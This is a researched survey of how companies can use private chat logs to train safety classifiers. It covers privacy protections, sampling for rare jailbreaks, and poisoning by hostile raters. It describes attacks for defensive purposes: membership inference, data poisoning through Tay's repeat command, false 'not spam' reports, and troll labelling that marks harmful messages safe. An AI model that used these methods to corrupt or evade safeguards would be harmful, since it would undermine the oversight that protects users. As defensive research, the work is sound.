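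The standard test also assumes that a model writes from left to right, but diffusion language models fill in gaps anywhere in a text. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) therefore tests whether an attacker who knows a model's response can recover the private prompt that came before it. Stock refusals and crisis messages would give an attacker many known responses to start from.

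### Whether a classifier leaks less

A safety classifier can reveal that a particular text was in its training data, even though it can't generate text. Discovering this is called membership inference, and it works because models tend to make more confident predictions on examples they were trained on.

Shokri and colleagues demonstrated membership inference in 2017 on classifiers that they trained through commercial services. For classifiers of shopping records, their attack correctly identified whether a record had been in the training data 94% of the time on Google's service and 74% on Amazon's. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Hiding the classifier's confidence scores doesn't prevent the attack. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2021) altered an input step by step and measured how much change it took to flip the label. Training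 examples usually needed more change than other inputs, and the attack performed about as well as attacks that used the scores.

These classifiers were small and had often trained many times on the same few thousand examples. Large models trained on each text only about once are harder to attack. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan et al., 2024) tested models of up to 12 billion parameters on their original training data and found that the attacks barely beat chance. A safety classifier is probably harder to attack than the small classifiers but easier than the large models, since companies often fine-tune a pretrained language model on a much smaller labelled set.

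The attacker also needs to have the text already, or something very close to it. A controlling partner who has copied a message from a victim's phone could learn at most that the company used it to train a safety classifier, and so had probably flagged it. That still reveals something private, but much less than a chat model would by reciting the message to a stranger. Training only the classifier on sensitive logs is therefore a useful protection, provided the company keeps the classifier's weights private.

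### What masking misses

Masking replaces names, numbers and other identifiers with placeholders. Simple tools look for fixed patterns, such as the format of a phone number. Privacy Filter, which OpenAI released in April 2026, also uses the surrounding words. It marks eight kinds of information: people, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. OpenAI itself uses a fine-tuned version.

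The table shows the model's recall, the share of personal information that it finds, in tests from the model card that OpenAI (2026) published.

| Test | Recall |
|---|---|
| General multilingual benchmark | 98.0% |
| Invented medical and legal questions, before fine-tuning | 79.5% |
| The same questions, after fine-tuning on 10% of the training examples | 96.0% |
| Short English texts with a clue before the identifier ("my landline number is ...") | 86.3% |
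| Identifiers with no clue at all | 58.4% |
| Identifiers with unusual spacing | 63.1% |
| Numbers spelled out as words | 67.4% |

If safety logs contained a million tokens of personal information, a filter with 98% recall would miss 20,000 of them, and one with 79.5% recall would miss 205,000. The medical and legal questions are the test most like a safety log, although unusual types of account number lowered the score. The improvement after fine-tuning suggests that a company should label some of its own flagged chats and fine-tune the filter on them before relying on it.

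Masking can also vary by language. In a test on invented text, its recall was 92% for Mandarin but 80% for Hausa. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that, among similar languages, models memorise more from those with less training data. Personal information in these languages may therefore be both masked less reliably and memorised more.

Even perfect masking leaves the story. Suppose a user writes:

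> My husband Daniel Marsh broke my wrist again on Sunday. I can't go to the clinic in Port Ellery because his sister is the only nurse there, and he coaches the under-12s, so everyone would hear. Ring me on 555 0142, not the landline.

After masking, the text might read:

> My husband [name] broke my wrist again on Sunday. I can't go to the clinic in [place] because his sister is the only nurse there, and he coaches the under-12s, so everyone would hear. Ring me on [phone], not the landline.

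Anyone from the town would recognise the couple. A company could also delete the mentions of the nurse and the football team, but then a reviewer would not know why "go to your local clinic" is a bad answer. OpenAI warns that Privacy Filter does not guarantee anonymity and recommends human review for sensitive material.

Masking can also remove the details that justified a label. A request for a named woman's home address is alarming partly because she is a private person, but if a placeholder replaces her name, the request may look like a search for a shop. Replacing real names and addresses with invented ones preserves more of the meaning, but somebody has to check that the replacements are consistent and don't belong to real people.

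### Removing duplicates, summarising and rewriting

Repetition makes models more likely to memorise text, so removing duplicates is one of the easiest ways to protect personal information. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal et al., 2022) found that models generated a passage that appeared ten times in training about a thousand times as often as one that appeared once. In safety logs, though, the number of duplicates matters, because a jailbreak that 500 people copy is more urgent than one that a single person tried. A company can keep the count and discard the copies. It also needs to mask any personal details in a logged jailbreak before generating variants for rapid response, or it will multiply those details.

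For some purposes, staff don't need individual conversations at all. Anthropic's Clio, a system that the company described in December 2024, works in stages:

1. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details.
2. Software groups similar summaries.
3. A model writes a title and description for each group.
4. Clio discards groups that come from too few users.
5. A model checks the remaining descriptions for private information.

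In a test on invented chats with known topics, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. It also helped Anthropic find errors in its safety classifiers, which had flagged people who uploaded their CVs and *Dungeons & Dragons* players who discussed combat. But Clio only describes groups of conversations, so someone still has to write or retrieve the training examples. The minimum group size that protects individuals can also hide a new attack used by only three accounts.

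A model can rewrite a log as a synthetic example, keeping the tactic of a jailbreak, or the dilemma of the woman with the broken wrist, but changing the people, place and circumstances. The new text can stay realistic enough to train on, and the company can delete the original. However, the model tends to remove the slang, typing errors and odd phrasing that made the real conversation valuable. It may also copy an identifying detail, so the company needs to compare each rewrite with its source. Rewriting usually still makes sense for sensitive disclosures, because the classifier needs to recognise the situation, not the person. If a jailbreak depends on exact wording, rewriting may destroy the attack, so masking is better.

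### Limiting access and deleting data

A company can restrict who reads flagged chats, record each access and keep the raw text on machines that can't send data elsewhere. These controls slow down researchers, who may have to work with masked text or apply for access. The OpenAI leak is a reason to apply the same rules to AI agents as to staff. An agent should not be able to read user data during a task that needs the open internet, even if this rules out some kinds of training.

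Once a model has trained on a chat, the only sure way to remove the chat's effect is to retrain the model without it, which is affordable for a small classifier but rarely for a large chat model. OpenAI's *Privacy Designed With Intelligence* says people can ask for verifiable personal data to be removed from model outputs. Blocking an output is quicker than retraining, but the information may remain in the model's weights.

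*Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training* (Borkar et al., 2025) found that removing some people's details and retraining the model could cause it to memorise other people's. A company should therefore repeat its extraction tests after a deletion, as well as checking that the deleted text has gone.

### Differential privacy

Every protection described so far depends on somebody finding the personal information or guessing how an attacker will look for it. Differential privacy avoids this by limiting how much one person's data can change the result of training, whatever the data contains.

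Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's data, and a training procedure M that includes some randomness. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) sets how far the probabilities may differ, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases where that limit fails. With ε = 2 and a negligible δ, no result can be more than about 7.4 times as likely with the person's data as without it. By studying the model, someone who was 1% sure that a person's chat was in the training data can become at most about 7% sure, and someone who was 50% sure can become at most about 88% sure. The protection at ε = 2 is therefore real but limited.

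In the usual method, the company calculates, at each training step, the adjustment to the model that each example would produce. It shrinks any adjustment above a fixed size, adds all the adjustments together and mixes in random noise. No example can then have a large effect, and the noise hides the small effect that remains. The noise also hides some of what the model should learn, and reducing that loss takes more data and computing power.

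The definition doesn't specify what counts as "one person's data". Under per-example protection, D and D′ differ by a single conversation or passage. If a user contributed 20 conversations, the guarantee for all 20 together can weaken from ε = 2 to ε = 40, which is too weak to be meaningful. Under per-user protection, the datasets differ by everything one user contributed. This suits chat logs better, since people return to the same illness or marriage in many conversations. However, the company must know which conversations came from the same user, which it can't do after removing every link to the account. It can instead replace each user ID with a random code, if it stores the key separately and restricts access to it.

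Per-user protection doesn't cover information that several users disclose. If a woman's relatives all discuss her illness from their own accounts, the limit applies to each relative separately, so the model may still learn about her from their combined conversations.

Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters, from scratch with differential privacy and released it in September 2025. The privacy guarantee was ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each passage of 1,024 tokens, not for each user. Google prompted the model with 50-token openings from its training data and detected no memorisation. VaultGemma performed worse than Google's ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size, scoring about 11% against about 40% on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. Google judged it roughly as useful overall as non-private models from about five years earlier.

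Differential privacy is more promising for fine-tuning, because a company can train the base model normally and apply the protection only to user data. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* (Charles et al., 2024) applied this approach to models with hundreds of millions of parameters, using data from hundreds of thousands of users. When users had varied data, limiting the total adjustment each user's data could make to the model generally worked better than limiting the adjustment from each example. The models were much smaller than a commercial chat model, but a safety classifier can be that small.

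The greatest drawback of differential privacy for safety training may be the guarantee itself. A model with strong per-user protection must turn out almost the same whether or not any one account's logs were in the training data, so it can learn very little about a new jailbreak that only one account has tried. The same limit would also restrict a hostile account's influence. Differential privacy therefore suits patterns that appear in many users' conversations, such as how people ask harmless questions about medicines. To teach a classifier about a jailbreak that has appeared only once, a company has to handle the log outside the guarantee, for example by having someone write new examples of the attack that contain nothing about the user.

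## Choosing which conversations to label

After a company has removed the conversations it may not use and masked the rest, it still has far more than people can read, and almost all of them are harmless. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI handled this for an early version of its moderation classifier. In a sample of prompts, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats. At those rates, people would need to read about 250,000 randomly chosen prompts to find 100 about self-harm, and almost 590,000 to find 100 containing hateful threats.

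The 2022 work also compares classifiers trained with and without production data, a comparison OpenAI does not give for its current model. OpenAI trained one classifier on public and synthetic examples and another on the same examples plus 60,000 labelled production samples. On production traffic, adding those samples raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.086 to 0.621 for self-harm and from 0.551 to 0.843 for hateful content. Quantity alone probably doesn't explain the gain, because in another test the classifier got worse when OpenAI added a large amount of unchecked synthetic text to its training set.

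### OpenAI's method in 2022

OpenAI drew a large random sample of production data, masked personal information and scored every item with its latest classifier. Three samplers then chose items for people to label:

- The random sampler ignored the scores, so part of the training data kept the same mix as the traffic.
- The high-score sampler picked at random from items that scored above a threshold in some category. These were likely to be harmful, or else false positives.
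- The uncertainty sampler picked items with scores closest to 0.5, such as the question about cleaning products.

OpenAI pooled the results and reweighted them by metadata it doesn't specify, giving each group a weight proportional to the square root of its number of samples. If one group had 10,000 samples and another had 100, the larger group would count 10 times as much as the smaller one instead of 100 times.

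Markov and colleagues compared active learning with random sampling, starting both from the same 6,000 public examples. In each of three rounds, they scored 500,000 production samples, chose about 2,000 to label and retrained the classifier. The table shows the share of chosen samples in some of the categories.

| Category | Random sampling | Active learning | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17.1 times |
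| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 11.7 times |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 20.6 times |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22.3 times |
| Safe | 96.57% | 59.54% | |

At these rates, 6,000 labels would yield about two hateful threats with random sampling and about 40 with active learning. Active learning also improved the classifier more than random sampling did in every category. But the table doesn't show how varied the harmful examples are, and 40 similar threats would teach the classifier less than 40 varied ones. OpenAI called its strategy quite simple and had not tried sampling for diversity, because of the computation required.

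People also make mistakes when they label. OpenAI periodically split its training set in two, trained a model on each half and used each model to score the other half. It flagged examples where the model disagreed with the label, then audited a random portion of them. If more than 30% of the audited labels were wrong, people relabelled all the flagged examples. This catches labels that don't fit the rest of the data, but not mistakes that labellers make consistently, since both halves would contain them.

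OpenAI found that simple agreement between labellers and auditors was a poor measure of quality, because a labeller who marked everything safe would be right about 97% of the time on random traffic. Auditors therefore checked, for each category, ten items that labellers had marked harmful and ten that the classifier scored above 50%. This audit would still miss a harmful message if the labeller had marked it safe and the classifier had scored it at 50% or below.

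### What later systems changed

Language models can now apply most of the labels. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest in which a language model uses a written policy to label a daily sample of content. It costs less than a tenth as much as human review and is about fifteen times faster. On examples checked by experts, its accuracy was within about 3% of human reviewers'. The lower cost makes much larger random samples affordable. However, a model may label chat logs less accurately, because people write jailbreaks to mislead language models, and a jailbreak that worked on the chat model may also fool the labeller.

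*Enhancing User Safety* (Kumar, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method for finding examples, which Google uses for adverts that are offensive only alongside a particular search. Google links similar adverts in a network and spreads the label "offensive" from known examples to their neighbours, which gives it many more candidates. This works well for variants of a known problem but is unlikely to find an unrelated one. Google also trains on adverts that its existing filters rejected, because a model trained only on what got through would lack examples of what the filters already catch. It judges the result with a separate model of a different design, which is less likely to share the trained model's blind spots.

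Anthropic relies less on logs for its main training set. According to *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic lists harmful and harmless categories, generates many synthetic prompts and answers from the list, and varies their style and language. It is then no harder to produce examples for rare categories than for common ones, but somebody has to think of each category first. Besides the classifiers that work during a chat, Anthropic runs more powerful ones offline to look for jailbreaks.

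### What the current classifier misses

When a company chooses training examples by classifier score, the current classifier strongly influences what the next one learns. Suppose the company takes its attack examples from conversations the classifier flagged. Out of a million conversations, 500 use a known attack and 100 use a new one. The classifier catches 90% of the known attacks and 5% of the new ones.

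| | Known attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 500 | 100 |
| Conversations in the log of flagged attacks | 450 | 5 |
| Share of all attacks | 83% | 17% |
| Share of logged attacks | 98.9% | 1.1% |
| Expected number in a 1% random audit | 5 | 1 |

Anyone who looks only at the log will think the new attack is very rare and will overrate the classifier, which misses 10% of the known attacks but 24% of all attacks. The five logged examples of the new attack are probably unusual as well, because the classifier is most likely to catch versions that resemble known attacks. Training on these five may do little to help it catch the other 95.

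A random audit doesn't have this bias, but reviewers have to read many conversations to find a rare attack. If they read 1% of the traffic, or 10,000 conversations, they would expect to find one case of the new attack, and they would have a 37% chance of finding none. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, they would have to read almost 30,000.

Uncertainty sampling helps if the new attack scores near 0.5. If the classifier is confident that the attack is harmless, neither uncertainty sampling nor high-score sampling will pick it. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Silcock and Löwe, 2026) tested a closely similar problem with hate speech against religious groups, which made up 1.3% of a collection of social media comments. The first 100 labelled comments included 50 hateful ones, all aimed at Muslims. Each sampling strategy then chose another 1,000 comments to label,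 100 at a time. The researchers ran each strategy 25 times and measured how much of the hate speech against other religions the final classifier caught.

The classifier caught 2% with uncertainty sampling and 17% with random sampling, so this form of active learning had made the gap worse. The best strategy, discriminative active learning, reached 55%. It trains a second model to distinguish labelled comments from unlabelled ones, then picks the comments that look least like anything already labelled, without using the first classifier's prediction of whether a comment is hateful. Of the 101 hateful comments this strategy found, 94 were about the religions missing at the start.

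The result depends heavily on the task. In the same study, the researchers started with news articles about world affairs and left out sport. Every active strategy caught 86–91% of the sports articles, compared with 56% for random sampling, probably because sports articles are easy to recognise once a few have labels. Jailbreaks disguised as ordinary requests seem more like the hate speech, but two datasets and one small classifier are too little evidence to be sure. Even with the best strategy for hate speech, the classifier's precision was below 0.2, so more than four in five of its flags were wrong.

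### The selective-labels problem

Statisticians call this kind of bias "selective labels". *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) uses the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases them, so the known outcomes come from people judges considered safe to release. D'Amour (2025) writes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new system comes from the decision system people want to improve. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists social media moderation among the fields with this problem.

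A court can't find out what a jailed defendant would have done if released, but a company can still label an unflagged conversation if it has kept the conversation, has permission to read it, and can pay for the labeling. The company does face the court's problem with blocked requests, because it never sees how the chat model would have answered, including whether it would have refused. The company can send a blocked request to a test copy of the model, but it can't know what the user would have typed next.

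Research on selective labels also supports using several detectors. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that judges differ, so a case that has no outcome under one judge might have had one under another. Detectors differ too. In *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) ran two detectors on a million conversations with OpenAI's models. Detoxify flagged 8.12% of user messages as toxic and OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 6.05%, but only 3.73% were flagged by both. The researchers checked messages that only one detector had flagged and found that most were toxic. A company that used only OpenAI's classifier would have missed about four in ten of the messages that either detector flagged.

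A second classifier can't reveal what both miss, and two classifiers trained on similar data probably miss many of the same things. The order in which a company runs them also matters. To save computing power during chats, the design in Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* screens every exchange with a lightweight classifier and passes only the ones it flags to a more accurate one. But if a company took its training examples only from the second stage, they would include nothing that the first stage missed. Running the stronger classifier on a random share of the exchanges that the first stage let through would recover some of them with modest extra computing.

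### Who is missing from the logs

Even a perfect sampling method can select only from the conversations in the pool. Conversations from users who have opted out are mostly missing, and a safety-flag exception adds back only those that the current safeguards flag. If all the attackers in the example had opted out, the exception would supply the same 450 known attacks and 5 new ones. Reviewers who randomly audited the conversations available for training would find none of the other 145 attacks, however many conversations they read.

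Business and API traffic is usually missing as well, which excludes some attackers and a lot of harmless text that looks nothing like a chat, such as long templates that a program fills in thousands of times. A classifier trained only on consumer chats may do badly on both.

Languages are unevenly represented in training data. Only about 5% of the samples in OpenAI's 2022 training set were not in English, and Markov and colleagues acknowledged that they had not rigorously tested the classifier on other languages. Random sampling finds too few harmful examples in rarely used languages. If a language accounts for 0.1% of traffic and 0.1% of its conversations are harmful, a random sample of a million conversations will contain about one harmful example in that language. A company needs to set a minimum number of labels for each language, or write examples in that language.

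Careless attackers fill the log with copied jailbreaks, which far outnumber the few traces that careful attackers leave. In WildChat, Zhao and colleagues searched for the seven most prominent jailbreak prompts, many of them exact copies of text circulating online. The most common appeared 3,903 times but came from only 211 users, or about 18 uses each. These figures are approximate because the researchers identified users by internet address. Someone who writes a new jailbreak, uses it twice and tells nobody would be hard to notice among so many copies. Sampling by user or by distinct prompt would stop the copies from using up the labelling budget, but it would not make the careful attacker easier to recognise.

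By contrast, both score-based samplers often pick harmless users who resemble attackers, such as crime novelists, nurses who ask about overdoses, and people who study extremism. Their conversations are some of the most useful in the training set if they are labeled correctly, but hurried labels can train the classifier to flag more people like them. The choice of data can also lead a classifier to treat harmless features as warning signs. OpenAI's testers found that the character "#" raised the hate score of a text, probably because many of the hateful training examples were short tweets from academic datasets.

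Selecting so many suspicious conversations also distorts the classifier's scores. About 40% of the samples that OpenAI chose by active learning were harmful, compared with 3.4% of random ones. If a classifier trained on the selected samples, and live traffic differed only in having the lower rate of harm, a score that meant a 50% chance of harm in training would mean about a 5% chance in live traffic. The company should set its thresholds on a random sample of traffic, not on the training examples.

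### What public chat logs represent

Companies do not publish their logs, so outside researchers often use WildChat to study real conversations or test classifiers. Its creators let people use OpenAI's models for free, without an account, if they agreed that their conversations could be released. About 22% of the users were in the United States, 16% in Russia and 10% in China, and 53% of the messages were in English. WildChat is therefore more varied in language than most public datasets, but not necessarily typical.

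*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared a larger version of WildChat with conversations from about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. WildChat users were most like the heaviest Copilot users. Among people active on ten days or fewer, 14.5% of WildChat conversations were about programming and 21.6% were about creative writing, compared with 5.1% and 3.5% on Copilot. Travel made up 0.6% of WildChat and 3.2% of Copilot. WildChat therefore tests a classifier's false positive rate much more thoroughly on code and fiction than on holidays and shopping.

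Automated use also distorts the dataset. The researchers found so many templated requests for tasks such as translation in later months that they excluded everything from September 2024 onward from their main analysis. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), which also uses WildChat, warns that the dataset may overrepresent certain users, platforms and models.

Other public collections have different gaps. *ShareChat* (2025) contains conversations that people published through share links. More than 70% come from ChatGPT and less than 1% from Claude, and people tend to share conversations they think are appropriate or valuable. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) therefore treats ShareChat as evidence of what people make public, not of ordinary private use. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), researchers paid people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their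 complete ChatGPT histories. This dataset includes countries that others cover poorly, but it misses people who use AI mainly through WhatsApp or a search engine. Careful attackers are unlikely to sell their chat histories or post links to them, so these collections represent harmless users and careless attackers better than the careful attackers a safeguard most needs to stop.

### Weighting by the chance of selection

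A company can sample suspicious conversations heavily and still estimate how common an attack is, if it records each conversation's chance of selection. Let πᵢ be the probability that conversation i is chosen for labelling, and let yᵢ be 1 if it turns out to be the attack and 0 if not. The estimated number of attacks in the traffic is the sum over the labelled conversations:

N̂ = Σ yᵢ / πᵢ

A conversation with a 1% chance of selection counts as 100 when it is chosen, because on average only one in 100 such conversations is chosen. Over many samples, the estimates average out to the true number.

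In the worked example, suppose the company labels every flagged conversation (π = 1) and 1% of the rest (π = 0.01). Five of the new attacks are in the flagged group and count as 1 each. The other 95 are in the rest, where reviewers find 0.95 of them on average, each counting as 100. The average estimate is 5 + 95 = 100, which is correct, but any single estimate can be far off. There is a 38% chance that reviewers find none of the 95, which gives an estimate of 5, and a 37% chance that they find one, which gives 105.

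Pinterest uses this approach every day. Dobi and colleagues give each item a sampling weight of Cᵛ × (sᵞ + ε), where C is its number of views, s is its risk score, and v and γ control how strongly each one counts. In three policy areas, including the risk score raised the share of harmful items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. The small constant ε gives items with very low risk scores some chance of selection. If ε is too small, however, that chance is negligible. An item with a one-in-a-million chance will almost never be chosen, and it would distort the whole estimate if it were.

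When πᵢ is zero, the conversation never enters the sample, so no weight can make up for it, and the estimate is too low by the number of attacks in the excluded group. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova warn in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) that standard corrections for biased samples often fail with selective labels, even when the records contain every relevant fact. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives exact estimates only by assuming that every kind of case has some chance of being labeled and that the recorded facts explain which cases are. Conversations from opted-out users and business customers violate the first assumption. A company can report a weighted estimate for the traffic it sampled, but it should not present it as an estimate for all its users.

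The same weights are less useful for training. Weighting each example by 1/π would restore the traffic's natural mix, in which harmful examples are scarce. One wrong label with a weight of 100 could also badly skew the classifier. It is usually better to train on the enriched sample and use the weights only to measure how well the classifier works.

### Searching for new attacks

Novelty search looks for conversations unlike anything in the training set, whatever score the classifier gives them. Discriminative active learning is one version. When the task is easy, it can waste labels. In Silcock and Löwe's news experiment, it found 83 articles of the kind they wanted, while uncertainty sampling found 219. In live traffic, a popular new film or a change in the school syllabus also looks novel, and an attacker can write strange text so that the search selects it. Choosing varied examples isn't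 enough either. Another strategy that spread its choices across the whole hate-speech collection did no better than random sampling.

Grouping similar conversations before review reduces the waste, but it can hide rarely used attacks. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) warns that an earlier self-updating guardrail might never adapt to new harms that look like ordinary traffic. The paper's own method sends reviewers only groups of at least 30 unusual conversations. The 100 new attacks in the example would meet that threshold if the software recognised them as similar, but an attack used five times would not.

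User reports can reveal problems that no sampler would find, but they are a poor guide to how common those problems are. At Pinterest, the measured share of views that went to harmful content correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. The victim of an abusive post on a social network can report it, but in a private conversation with a chatbot, the person who sees the harmful answer is often the one who asked for it. User reports about chatbots are therefore likely to contain many complaints about refusals and few successful jailbreaks. Reports of jailbreaks have to come from security researchers, business customers and people who watch the forums where attackers share their methods.

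Red teams can cover cases that the company can't find in its logs. They can test an excluded business product, write attacks in a rare language, or imitate a careful attacker, all without using anyone's private conversations. But they find only what they think to look for. They also can't tell the company how many real users have tried the same thing, because a red-team example has no π.

Finding the first example of a rare type of conversation is the hardest part. *Gandalf the Red* (2025) is a study of prompts from a game in which players try to trick a model into revealing a password. The researchers wanted to sort the attacks into types, some of them rare. They began with random samples, and when a type was too rare to turn up that way, they sometimes searched for prompts similar in meaning to a chosen text. Once they had a few positive and negative examples, they used active learning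 to choose which prompts to label next, and 100 to 200 labels per type were enough for their purpose.

A company can do the same with a new jailbreak. Once it has one confirmed case, whether from an audit, a report or a red team, it can search its stored traffic for similar conversations. It can also check a random sample of the less similar ones to see whether the search was too narrow. It has to search before it deletes the unflagged conversations, which for some chats means within 30 days.

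## When hostile users rate and label the model's answers

Labels from paid staff are expensive, so companies also learn from the ratings and reports that users submit for free. Attackers can submit these too. They tried to mislead learning systems well before today's chat models, as two cases from Microsoft and Google show.

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked like a teenager, on Twitter in March 2016. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*, Microsoft promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". Tay was soon posting racist messages, and Microsoft took it offline in less than 16 hours. Peter Lee, a corporate vice president, blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability. In his apology, quoted on the University of Texas site Ethics Unwrapped, he said Microsoft had expected the AI to improve through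 contact with more people.

According to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, the weak point was a command that made Tay repeat whatever a user typed. Attackers used it to fill Tay's training data with offensive language, which Tay later used unprompted with other people. Tay therefore learned from the users' text, not from ratings or labels. It is unclear how much of the abuse Tay had learned, because repeating a message on command takes no training.

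Gmail's spam filter, by contrast, learned from users' labels. Bursztein (2018), who led Google's anti-abuse research, writes in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam", hoping that the filter would learn to let it through. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein doesn't say whether any of them worked.

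In an earlier experiment, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues used a similar attack to make another spam filter, SpamBayes, useless. They controlled only 1% of its training messages. Gmail was probably harder to mislead because it combined several classifiers with a system that tracked senders' reputations.

Attackers can also falsely report harmless content. In 2017, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to push it down the app stores' rankings. Bursztein advises companies to check whether feedback is authentic and combine it with other evidence before acting on it.

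### Filtering out trolls

Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta studied how much false labels damage a safety classifier, and how well a filter can limit the damage, in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022). They built a benchmark called SafetyMix from chat messages with reliable labels. They assigned about ten messages to each imaginary user and made half of the users "trolls" who gave false labels. They trained a small classifier on 200 messages and tested it on 1,000 others with correct labels. They weighted safe and unsafe messages equally in the error rate, so guessing would score about 50%.

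With honest users only, the classifier's error rate was 4%. The standard trolls gave the wrong label 80% of the time, so about 40% of all the labels were wrong, and the error rate rose to 31%. The most successful filter against them looked at both the user and the individual message:

1. Split the training messages into several parts. For each part, train a model on all the others and have it predict the labels of the part left out.
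2. For each user, calculate how often the user's labels disagree with these predictions.
3. If the share of disagreements exceeds a chosen threshold, remove everything from that user.
4. For the remaining users, remove only the messages whose labels disagree with the predictions.
5. Train a model on what remains and use it to clean the validation set, a small set of messages that helps decide when to stop training.
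6. Train the final classifier on the cleaned data.

Suppose the threshold is 50%. If a user's labels disagree with the predictions on eight of ten messages, the filter removes all ten. If they disagree on two, it removes only those two. Checking users as well as messages helps because a troll usually gives many false labels, and a pattern across ten messages is easier to recognise than one suspicious label.

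The table shows the error rates for the main filters. The last column shows the result when the researchers removed all the bad data and nothing else, which a company couldn't do in practice.

| What half of the users do | No filter | Remove messages | Remove users | Remove both | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label honestly, like everyone else | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% |
| Give the wrong label 80% of the time | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 8% |
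| Do the same with deliberately difficult messages | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 5% |
| Mark everything safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Mark everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Give random labels 80% of the time | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| Submit only difficult harmful messages, marked safe | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 5% |

The combined filter cut the error from 31% to 12% against the standard trolls. It removed 83% of the troll examples, but only 54% of the examples it removed were from trolls, so it also discarded a lot of good data. When every user was honest, the filter raised the error from 4% to 5%, so a company with few trolls might do slightly better without it.

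The last row shows a more worrying result. When trolls submitted only harmful messages marked safe, every filter that removed messages made the classifier worse. Flipping the suspicious labels instead also failed, with an error of 29%. The best alternative, which gradually blended users' labels with the classifier's own predictions, had an error of 21%, the same as using no filter.

A likely reason is that nobody in the training data had labelled this kind of difficult message correctly. A model trained on the trolls' labels learns that such messages are safe, so it agrees with the trolls and may distrust honest users. The filter that removed individual messages caught only 12% of the troll examples here, and 71% of what it removed came from honest users. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the filter that removed entire users removed only trolls' data, caught 63% of it, and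 still had the highest error, 38%. Ju and colleagues do not explain this result. With only 200 training messages, a few examples can make a large difference.

Real attackers may well behave like the trolls in the last row. Gmail's attackers reported spam as legitimate mail, and someone who wants a jailbreak to keep working has little reason to label anything except jailbreaks. A company therefore needs people it trusts to label difficult harmful messages correctly, and can't rely on a filter that learns what is normal from the users the filter is meant to check.

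### Ratings from BlenderBot 3

Meta also had data from BlenderBot 3, a chatbot it released to the US public in August 2022. Unlike Tay, it did not learn during conversations. According to *BlenderBot 3* (2022), Meta planned to retrain it on successive large batches of data, which gave the company time to inspect the data first.

Ju and colleagues tried a softer version of their filter on 527 user messages from 81 conversations. It scores each message x as

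score(x) = α × f(x) + (1 − α) × g(the user's other messages)

Here f measures how trustworthy one message appears, g is the average of f over everything else the user wrote, and α sets how much the message itself counts. The filter removes messages with low scores. On this data, it identified poor messages better when it considered the user's other messages than when it judged each message alone. The test shows that poor messages tend to come from the same people, but its users had not labelled anything, so it doesn't show whether false ratings do too.

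Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) studied users' ratings in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*. Their dataset grew to more than 353,000 conversations, with over 155,000 instances of feedback. About 30% of the users had what the researchers called adversarial conversations, in which a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of the messages. This rough definition covers both people who tested the chatbot and people who just sent abuse.

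Many of these users still seem to have rated honestly. In adversarial conversations, paid annotators judged 80.9% of the liked answers good, compared with 76.6% of the unrated answers. In ordinary conversations, the figures were 91.7% and 84.8%. Likes were therefore still informative in adversarial conversations, though less so than in ordinary ones.

Complaints were less reliable. When users marked an answer as inappropriate, annotators judged it good 44% of the time in ordinary conversations and 50% of the time in adversarial ones. Treating each complaint as an "unsafe" label would have trained a classifier on many wrong labels, most of which would have occurred without any attack.

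Xu and colleagues trained models on ratings, on annotators' labels, and on both, then tested how well each model distinguished good answers from bad ones and safe messages from unsafe ones.

| Training data | Accuracy, good or bad | Accuracy, safe or unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Users' ratings (94,428 before the researchers set some aside for testing) | 80.7% | 79.4% |
| Users' ratings after filtering out unreliable users | 82.0% | 79.7% |
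| Annotators' labels (22,928 before the same step) | 88.8% | 90.4% |
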